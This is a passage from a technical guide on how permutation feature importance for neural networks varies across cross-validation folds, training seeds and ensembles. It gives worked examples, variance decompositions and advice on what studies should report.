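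A corrected interval still describes learner importance. Burk and colleagues ran a simulation in which x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known, and the corrected 95 percent interval for x₂ with boosted trees was 0.0005 to 0.0017. The interval is not wrong, because the trees did rely on x₂ very slightly, but it doesn't mean that x₂ matters in the world.

### When similar predictions guarantee similar importances

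Suppose two fold networks, f and g, make almost the same predictions on held-out rows. Under squared error, there is a limit to how far their importances can differ. The derivation uses four kinds of quantity, each a root-mean-square average:

- d, the difference between the two networks' predictions on real rows
- d*, the same difference after one feature is shuffled
- r, a network's error on real rows
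- r*, a network's error on the shuffled rows.

If the predictions differ by d, the errors r of f and g can differ by at most d (this is the triangle inequality). The loss is r², and the difference between two squares is the difference between the numbers times their sum. The two losses on real rows therefore differ by at most d × (r of f + r of g). The same holds on shuffled rows with d* and r*. Adding the two limits gives

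difference in importance ≤ d × (r of f + r of g) + d* × (r* of f + r* of g).

Agreement on real rows makes only d small. To say anything about d*, we need to know how unusual the shuffled rows are. Let C be the largest factor by which any combination of feature values is more common among shuffled rows than among real ones. A disagreement between the networks at some combination then counts at most C times as much after shuffling, which gives

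d*² ≤ C × d².

If the shuffled feature is independent of the others, shuffling doesn't change how common any combination is. C is then 1 and d* equals d apart from chance, so similar predictions guarantee similar importances.

C can be large when features are dependent. Suppose two yes/no features are each "yes" half the time and agree in a share q of the rows. Each of the two disagreeing combinations (yes/no and no/yes) makes up (1 − q)/2 of the real rows but a quarter of the shuffled ones, so C = 1/(2(1 − q)). This is 5 when the features agree in 90 percent of rows and 50 when they agree in 99 percent. If the features are exact duplicates, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

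The temperature sensors are an example of the worst case. The networks 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ make identical predictions on every real row, so d is 0. Both errors are also 0. Shuffling x₁ makes their predictions differ by 1.13. The limit on the difference in importance is then 1.6, and the actual difference is 1.62 − 0.02 = 1.6, which equals the limit.

C is also infinite for two normally distributed features with any nonzero correlation, because shuffling makes some extreme combinations vastly more common. If two networks differ only by a linear function of the two features, shuffling can increase the mean squared difference between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − |ρ|), which is 10 when the correlation ρ is 0.9. Real networks may differ in nonlinear ways, so this limit may not apply to them.

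Even with independent features, the guarantee requires very close predictions. Suppose both networks have an error r of 0.5 and an error r* of 0.7, so the feature's importance is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If their predictions differ by 0.05, a tenth of their error, the importances could differ by up to 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.12, half the score. The actual difference is usually much smaller, because it reaches this limit only if the networks disagree most on the rows where their errors are largest. But saying that the predictions were nearly the same is a weak argument unless someone has measured the difference.

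### Checking the networks on the same shuffled rows

The analyst can't calculate C for a real table, so it is better to measure d* directly. This requires setting aside some rows before making the folds, because in ordinary cross-validation every row has helped train all but one of the networks.

1. Run every fold's network on the reserved rows and compute the mean squared difference in predictions, d², for each pair of networks.
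2. Shuffle one feature in these rows and save the altered table.
3. Run every network on the same altered table and compute d*² for each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other features of interest.

None of these steps uses the outcomes, so the reserved rows can be unlabeled. This helps in fields such as medicine, where there may be many measurements but few confirmed diagnoses. If the outcomes are known, the same predictions also give each network's importance scores. Any differences between the scores then come from the networks rather than from different test rows.

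If d and d* are both small compared with the errors, the networks will give similar scores for that feature. Any differences in ranking in the original cross-validation probably arose because each fold had its own test rows. If d is small but d* is large, the networks make similar predictions on the real data but different ones on the combinations that shuffling created. More held-out rows won't show which network is right about those combinations, so the analyst should shuffle the correlated features as a group or use conditional permutation. If d itself is large, the networks have learned different functions, and anyone interpreting just one of them needs a reason for choosing it.

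The two differences also give an estimate of how much extrapolation inflates the scores. In the 2021 version of their paper, Molnar and colleagues prove that if a training procedure is right on average, its expected importance under squared error exceeds that of the true function by

variance between models on shuffled rows − variance between models on real rows.

The mean squared difference between two independent models is twice the variance between them, so the excess is about (d*² − d²)/2, averaged over pairs. If d² is 0.01 and d*² is 0.09, about 0.04 of the feature's importance comes from disagreement on shuffled rows. Fold networks are not independent, so the true excess is probably larger. The condition is also hard to meet. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no reason to expect models to be right on average about combinations that never occur in the data.

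### Separating folds from seeds

Ordinary cross-validation can't show whether a difference between two networks comes from their training rows or their seeds. To find out, the analyst can choose several seeds and train one network for every combination of fold and seed. The analyst should then score all the networks on the same reserved rows, with the same shuffles.

The table shows invented importance scores for one feature, with three folds and three seeds.

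| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 left out | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Fold 2 left out | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Fold 3 left out | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An analyst who used seed 1 throughout would see scores of 0.53, 0.49 and 0.48 and conclude that the feature's importance is stable at about 0.50. With seed 2, the same analyst would be just as confident that it is 0.30.

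A standard analysis of variance separates the sources. The fold averages have a variance of 0.0004 and the seed averages a variance of 0.01. Part of each is leftover variation that neither folds nor seeds explain by themselves. To measure it, subtract each cell's row and column averages from its score and add back the overall average. Then square the nine results, add them up and divide by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. This gives 0.00015. The estimates are

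- variance from folds = 0.0004 − 0.00015/3 = 0.00035, a standard deviation of 0.019
- variance from seeds = 0.01 − 0.00015/3 = 0.00995, a standard deviation of 0.10.

In general, the first line divides the leftover variance by the number of seeds, and the second divides it by the number of folds. An estimate can be slightly negative, in which case the analyst treats it as zero.

Changing the seed affects the importance scores about five times as much as changing the fold here, so the useful next step is to train with more seeds. If the fold had the larger effect, extra seeds would help little and the analyst would need more data.

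The standard deviation across folds still understates how much importance would vary with new data, because the training sets overlap. If importance behaves like an average over training rows, multiplying the standard deviation by √(K − 1) corrects for the overlap. With three folds, this raises 0.019 to 0.026. The correction is rough at best for a network that can switch between quite different solutions when a few rows change.

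Five folds and five seeds take 25 training runs, or 10.4 hours with the 25-minute network from the earlier example. The estimates are still imprecise, because a standard deviation computed from five independent values has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Five folds and five seeds are therefore enough to distinguish a large source of variation from a small one, but not to measure either exactly.

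If a single seed controls both the division into folds and the starting weights, changing it changes both, and their effects can't be separated. The folds need their own seed, which stays fixed while the training seed changes.

### How published studies report importance across folds

Besides any evidence it gives about stability, cross-validation lets every row contribute to the importance scores. *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) compares a single 80/20 split with five folds, using networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. With five folds, the test detected more of the relevant features and its results varied less. Published studies use cross-validation in different ways, and few report how much the folds disagreed.

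Komlósi, Tóth and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of 1-Year Arrhythmia Recurrence after Ventricular Tachycardia Ablation*, predicted whether a dangerous heart rhythm would return after treatment in 337 patients. They ranked features using a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network with 17 features. They trained the network with five-fold cross-validation, shuffled each feature and measured the drop in AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient whose arrhythmia returns a higher risk than one whose arrhythmia does not. They repeated this 100 times with different seeds and averaged the results.

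This is far better than ranking with one network, and 100 seeds should be enough to average out the randomness of training. But the average doesn't show how much the 100 rankings differed, and all of them came from the same 337 patients. Komlósi and colleagues then chose their final model, a random forest, by taking the best of ten folds. Only 60 patients had a recurrence within a month, so each fold held about six of them, and the best fold may have scored highest because its patients were easy to classify.

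*Predicting software reuse using machine learning techniques*, a study of open-source Java programs, used eleven kinds of classifier, including a neural network. It computed permutation importance on the test data in each of 40 cross-validation runs and listed the ten most important features each time. Lists like these make stability easy to report, because readers can immediately understand a statement such as "in the top ten in 38 of 40 runs". As usual, the count is limited because the runs share most of their training rows.

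Horikawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Material Design of Porous Hydroxyapatite Ceramics via Inverse Analysis*, had only 50 samples of artificial bone material, so a separate score for each fold would have been very noisy. They used Gaussian mixture regression, which models the data as a blend of several normal distributions, and pooled the held-out predictions from all the folds. They then computed one R² with the real feature values and one with the shuffled values. When they shuffled a feature, they also shuffled each feature correlated with it, with a probability equal to the correlation. The pooled score is more stable than an average of scores from tiny folds, but it leaves no spread between folds to report. The four features that described the material's crystal structure came out as the most important, and about equally so, but the pooled scores don't show whether the separate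 models agreed about that.

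## Combining several trained networks within a fixed computing budget

An analyst who has trained several networks can score each feature's importance in every network and average the scores. Alternatively, the analyst can average the networks' predictions and measure how much the resulting ensemble's error rises when a feature is shuffled. The two methods can produce different rankings of the features.

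### Averaged importances and the importance of an ensemble

The inputs are the identical temperature sensors x₁ and x₂ from earlier and an independent feature x₃, all with variance 1. The outcome equals x₁ + 0.6x₃. Network A predicts 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.6x₃, and network B predicts 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.6x₃. Both are always right, and so is their ensemble, which predicts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃. The formula 2b²·Var(x) gives each feature's importance.

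| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Network B | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Importance for the ensemble | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The averaged scores place both sensors above x₃, while the ensemble's scores place x₃ first. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The 0.82 estimates the learner importance of x₁, while the 0.50 is the model importance of x₁ for the ensemble. The ensemble is a different model that relies equally on both sensors, so its error rises less when one of them fails.

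Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, discuss a theorem from 1994 by Krogh and Vedelsby that explains the gap. Under squared error,

ensemble's loss = average loss of the networks − disagreement,

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between the networks' predictions and the ensemble's. This holds on real rows and on shuffled rows. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

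ensemble importance = average importance − (disagreement on shuffled rows − disagreement on real rows).

Networks A and B make the same predictions on every real row. After x₁ is shuffled, their predictions differ from the ensemble's by 0.4 × (new x₁ − x₂), in opposite directions. The mean square of this difference is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, and subtracting it from 0.82 gives 0.50.

The choice between averaging scores and averaging predictions matters only for features that depend on other features. If a feature is independent of the others, the networks disagree equally on real and shuffled rows, apart from chance, and both procedures give the same importance, so x₃ scores 0.72 throughout.

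For those features, an ensemble can remove part of the inflation caused by extrapolation, which averaging the networks' importance scores doesn't do. The ensemble averages the predictions, so the networks' errors partly cancel before the loss squares them. If extrapolation adds 0.04 to the importance in a typical network, and the errors are independent across networks and average zero, an ensemble of ten networks reduces the excess to 0.004. Ensembling doesn't reduce errors that all the networks share, such as predictions that flatten out beyond the training data.

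An ensemble's single score also doesn't show how much its members differ. x₁ scored 0.50 in the ensemble, but 1.62 in one network and 0.02 in the other. The Rashomon importance distribution of Donnelly and colleagues keeps the models' scores separate for this reason.

Scoring an ensemble of M networks takes M forward passes per row, the same number as scoring the M networks separately. If every network runs on the same shuffled table, one set of predictions is enough to calculate the separate scores, their average and the ensemble's importance. For networks trained on different cross-validation folds, this requires reserved rows that none of them trained on.

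The equation requires squared error and a plain average of predictions. Wood and colleagues prove similar equations for other losses, if the ensemble combines predictions in a way that matches the loss. For logarithmic loss, this means taking the geometric mean of the class probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For accuracy, the effect of disagreement depends on the true classes, so no equally simple equation exists.

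### When an ensemble improves the estimate

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, by Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, compares the two procedures in theory and in experiments. The theory starts by splitting a model's excess error, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, into three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best network of the chosen architecture may not match the best possible predictor. Estimation error comes from the limited number of training rows, and optimization error comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

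Bagging, which averages the predictions of networks trained on different resamples of the rows, reduces estimation error. Averaging the predictions of networks trained on the same rows from different starting weights reduces optimization error. Approximation error mostly remains, because averaging can't recover a pattern that every network misses.

For LOCO, Paillard and colleagues show that the error in an importance score is the excess error of the network trained without the feature, minus the excess error of the full network, plus noise from the limited number of rows. Averaging LOCO scores reduces the noise but leaves the excess errors as they were. An ensemble reduces the excess errors too. If the predictions of any two networks have correlation ρ, an ensemble of B networks multiplies the error in the LOCO score by

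ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

apart from the noise. With ρ = 0.5 and ten networks, the factor is 0.55. This is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that the systematic errors of the full and reduced networks cancel.

The main experiments used three artificial datasets with 20 features, some useless or nearly useless, and as much noise as signal in the outcome. The networks had three hidden layers with 64, 32 and 8 units. Paillard and colleagues treated the importances estimated from 100,000 rows as the true values and measured how close each procedure came to them with 512 rows, over 100 seeds. For LOCO, the ensemble was more accurate on all three datasets and better at separating relevant features from useless ones. Averaging the separate scores sometimes gave less variable results, but with enough systematic error to make the total error higher. The ensemble also did better in a test with 100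 features and larger networks.

Two applications to medical data also support using an ensemble, though each has a limitation. In data on 572 breast cancer patients, LOCO scores from an ensemble of ten networks found known cancer genes sooner than averaged scores did. However, the researchers had shuffled the other 40 of the 50 genes across patients to make them uninformative, which also removed the correlations that make real gene data difficult. The second application predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, using ten sets of boosted trees. The ensemble explained 62 percent of the variance, compared with an average of 54 percent for its members. Some of that gap is probably due to the deliberately wide range of training settings, which would have produced some poor members.

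### Why permutation importance gains so little

When Paillard and colleagues repeated the 512-row benchmark with permutation importance, pooling the results for networks and random forests, the ensembles again predicted much better than their members, but their importance scores were barely better. This is because permutation importance uses the same model for both losses, so the squared part of the model's error appears twice and cancels. The remaining part is proportional to the error, and it averages out equally well whether the models are averaged before scoring or their scores are averaged afterward.

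Suppose, for example, that the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of x, which has variance 1 and is independent of the other features. One network has learned a slope of 0.8 and another 1.2, so their ensemble has the correct slope of 1. For LOCO, assume that the networks retrained without x are as good as possible.

| | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1.2 | Average of the scores | Ensemble | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
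| LOCO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permutation importance | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each network's slope is off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its loss and lowers its LOCO score by 0.04. The average of the two LOCO scores is therefore also 0.04 too low. The permutation score is 2 × learned slope × true slope, so it is 0.4 too low for one network and 0.4 too high for the other. These two errors cancel whether the analyst averages the scores or the predictions.

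Extra networks do help permutation importance. The experiment compared two ways of using the same networks, and both are better than relying on one network, which in this example would give 1.6 or 2.4.

The benchmark was also unlikely to show a benefit. One of its three datasets has independent features, for which the two procedures must agree under squared error, and the other two have feature correlations of only 0.3. The theory for permutation importance excludes near-duplicate features too, because it assumes that no combination of feature values is impossible or extremely rare. The disagreement equation implies that an ensemble can give quite different scores when features are strongly correlated, but these experiments don't show whether those scores would be more accurate.

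Paillard and colleagues also measured the stability of feature rankings. They computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings from different cross-validation folds and found it consistently higher for ensembles, with both networks and random forests. These results cover LOCO and SAGE, but not permutation importance. SAGE is a measure based on Shapley values that averages a feature's contribution to accuracy over all possible subsets of the other features.

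### Cheaper substitutes for separate training runs

Training many networks takes a lot of computing, and in 2022 two groups proposed ways to get more stable scores from less training or simpler models. Gyawali and colleagues averaged a network's importance scores over the epochs of a single training run, instead of using only the epoch with the lowest validation loss. In their image experiments, which did not use permutation importance, averaging raised the correlation between runs considerably for handwritten digits but only slightly for small photographs.

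Averaging over every epoch includes networks that have barely begun to learn. In another experiment, Gyawali and colleagues selected features from three medical datasets with a method that limits the false discovery rate to 20 percent. They trained networks with a penalty on large weights, set at 20 different strengths, and compared three choices of network.

| Dataset | Features available | Selected with the single best network | Selected with all epochs and settings | Selected with the 100 best networks |
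|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, proteins | 7,596 | 46 | 8 | 60 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Averaging all the networks selected fewer features than the single best network in two of the three datasets, while averaging only the 100 networks with the lowest validation loss selected more in all three. Nobody knows which of the selected features are relevant. In simulations where the relevant features were known, averaging the best networks found a larger share of them, 56 percent against 53 at one signal strength.

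Epoch averaging can't replace training with different seeds. With two identical sensors in the simplest network, the one that starts with the larger weight usually ranks first at every epoch, so the average keeps the order set by the seed. Averaging also saves less computation for permutation importance, because each saved epoch needs its own forward passes.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, averaged the parameters of networks instead of their importance scores. Their method, XTab, trains a small "mask" network that gives each feature an importance weight, along with a classifier that sees the features multiplied by the squares of those weights. They repeated the training with different seeds, averaged the parameters of the mask networks, and ranked features by the averaged mask's weights rather than by permutation importance.

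XTab was tested on an artificial dataset with ten features, three of which mattered, in a known order of importance. It ranked those three first and in the right order in all ten runs, while four other neural-network methods did so in zero to five runs. The comparison favors XTab because each of its runs combined several trainings, while each run of the other methods used only one. Permutation importance with a random forest and with boosted trees also gave the right order.

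If two equivalent networks have their hidden units in a different order, averaging their weights blends units that do different jobs. Uçar and Hajiramezanali found that the averaged mask could have a higher loss than its members, even when it ranked the features better. The method worked less well with five hidden layers, especially without limits on the size of the weights. To avoid extra training, they suggest using the networks from cross-validation, provided there are at least ten folds.

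A more recent option is to train a single network that imitates an ensemble. *TabM* (2024) describes such a network for tabular data. It makes several predictions per row, one from each ensemble member, and the members share most of their weights and train together. This takes much less compute than training separate networks. But the members probably differ less than separately trained networks would, so the spread of their importance scores is a poor measure of how much importance varies between training runs.

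### How to divide the budget between networks and rows

K-fold cross-validation leaves the analyst with K trained networks. Scoring each one on its own held-out fold takes the same number of forward passes as scoring one network on the whole table, because each row still passes through only one network per shuffle. With 10 million rows, 200 features and one shuffle per feature, either method takes 34 minutes. Scoring each network on its own fold also uses only held-out rows, whereas with five folds, a single network scored on the whole table would have trained on 80 percent of it.

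Using five networks also makes the average more accurate. Let τ be the standard deviation of a feature's importance between networks, and s the standard deviation of the rise in loss between rows. If M networks each score m different rows, and their errors are independent, then

variance of the average = τ²/M + s²/(M × m).

The total number of rows scored is M × m. For a fixed total, the second term stays the same however the analyst divides the rows among networks, while the first term shrinks with each added network. If τ is 0.02 and s is 1, scoring one network on 10 million rows reduces the row noise to 0.0003, but the score still has an error of about 0.02 as an estimate of learner importance. Scoring five networks on 2 million rows each reduces that error to 0.02/√5, or about 0.009.

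Fold networks share training rows, so their errors are not fully independent. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.2, the error of the average is 0.012 instead of 0.009. This is still well below 0.02, and the reduction requires no extra computation.

The calculation changes if the analyst has to train the networks first. More rows per network then mean fewer networks in the same time. Minimizing the variance for a fixed total time gives

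rows per network = (s/τ) × √(training time per network / scoring time per row).

In the example with 25-minute training runs, scoring a row with one shuffle of each feature takes 201 forward passes, or about 0.0002 seconds. The formula gives 50 × √(1,500/0.000201), or about 137,000 rows. The table compares three plans, using a separate held-out dataset of 10 million rows and assuming independent errors.

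| Networks | Rows scored per network | Repeats | Total time | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 | 6.0 hours | 0.020 |
| 5 | 2 million | 1 | 2.6 hours | 0.009 |
| 14 | 137,000 | 1 | 5.9 hours | 0.005 |

Most of the time in the first plan goes to making one network's scores extremely precise. The third plan takes slightly less time and has about a quarter of the error. The exact number of rows scored per network matters little. With 50,000 or 500,000 rows instead of 137,000, the error in the same total time would still be between 0.005 and 0.006.

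The formula requires an estimate of τ. The variance of the scores from a few networks equals τ² + s²/m on average, so subtracting s²/m gives an estimate of τ². With 2 million rows per network, this correction is negligible. With 1,000 rows split into five folds, the row noise in each score is 0.07, which is too large to estimate a τ of 0.02 reliably. Scoring all the networks on the same reserved rows helps in that case.

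### How many networks are enough

Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, point out that the common advice to "use enough seeds" never came with a number in earlier work. They choose a tolerance and keep adding trained models until two analysts who repeat the procedure with different seeds would probably get answers within that tolerance of each other. They study predictions and treatment effect estimates, not feature importance, but the same reasoning applies to an average of importance scores.

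For M networks with independent seeds, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of τ√(2/M). The analyst stops when

t × τ × √(2/M) ≤ tolerance,

where t is the value from the t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, about 2 for 95 percent confidence. With τ = 0.02, a tolerance of 0.02 requires 11 networks and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 34. The tolerance should depend on the gaps between features. Agreement to within 0.01 is unnecessary if the closest features that matter differ by 0.1.

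Williams and Schuler also derive a number of models that is enough even in the worst case. For a small network predicting the probability of a yes/no outcome, they needed 320 models to guarantee that two averaged predictions would differ by 0.1 or more at most 10 percent of the time. They expect far fewer to be enough in practice, so they prefer to measure the variation and add models as needed.

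Meeting the tolerance means only that a new set of seeds would give nearly the same average on the same data. A new sample of patients or measurements could still change the result, and using more seeds doesn't help estimate by how much.

### When one network is the right object

An auditor needs the model importance of the network in use, so the whole computing budget should go to evaluating that network on more rows. If a lender uses one network, averaging that network's scores with those of 13 others would make the answer less accurate.

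Analysts can easily audit the wrong network. After cross-validation, many train a final network on all the rows and deploy it. The fold networks' importances then describe networks that are only similar to the deployed one, and the analyst needs new rows to examine the deployed network itself. If the lender uses an ensemble, the auditor should measure the rise in the ensemble's loss instead of averaging the members' scores. If the lender retrains the network every month, each version needs its own audit, although learner importance can show how much the results are likely to change.

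Analyzing a single network is also the right choice for finding a fault. If one network makes absurd predictions in winter, the engineer wants to know how that network uses temperature.

### What a study should report

To judge an importance ranking, readers need to know how many networks it comes from and how those networks differed. A study should report the number of folds, the number of training seeds, and whether each fold used the same seed. It should also report how many rows it scored, whether those rows were held out, how many times it permuted each feature, and which loss it used. If the study combines networks, it should specify whether it averaged their importance scores or their predictions.

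The analyst should choose the seeds before seeing the results. Williams and Schuler describe a statistician who finds no effect of a drug, changes the seed, reruns the analysis and submits the new, significant result. A researcher could move a favorite gene to the top of a ranking in the same way, and a reader who saw only the final network could not tell.

A few seeds are enough to estimate average accuracy but not to describe stability. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) gives an example with tree ensembles in which results from three seeds would have suggested a mild advantage for one method, while 100 seeds showed a highly significant effect in the opposite direction. The spread between networks is also hard to estimate from so few. The 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three networks,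 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

The spread of ranks is worth reporting alongside the average importance. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a study with five folds and five seeds might present its top features.

| Feature | Average importance | Standard deviation between networks | Range of ranks | Networks with the feature in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
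| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1 | 25 of 25 |
| Humidity | 0.31 | 0.04 | 2–4 | 24 of 25 |
| Pressure | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2–5 | 14 of 25 |
| Wind speed | 0.21 | 0.05 | 2–5 | 11 of 25 |
| Cloud cover | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3–6 | 1 of 25 |

Temperature's rank is secure, but the order of pressure and wind speed is close to random. A bar chart from one network would have shown all five features in a definite order, without showing this difference. An average correlation between rankings, such as the one in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, is also useful, but it doesn't show which features changed rank.

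An analyst can make formal statements about feature ranks by applying the method of Neuhof and Benjamini to a table in which each line holds the scores from one network instead of one row of data. Neuhof and Benjamini did the equivalent with permutation importance for random forests that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. Each forest trained on a different sample of 3,000 rows, and all were scored on the same 600. The forests had nearly equal accuracy, but with ten of them the ranks were still uncertain. If a study compares ten features at 90 percent confidence with Holm's procedure, the strictest comparison requires an average gap of about 1.3 standard deviations with ten networks and 0.5 with 40. These figures assume independent networks, so they are too optimistic for networks trained on overlapping folds.

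The simplest safeguard is to publish every network's scores, so that readers can calculate whichever measure of stability suits their purpose. For 25 networks and 200 features, the file would contain 5,000 numbers.
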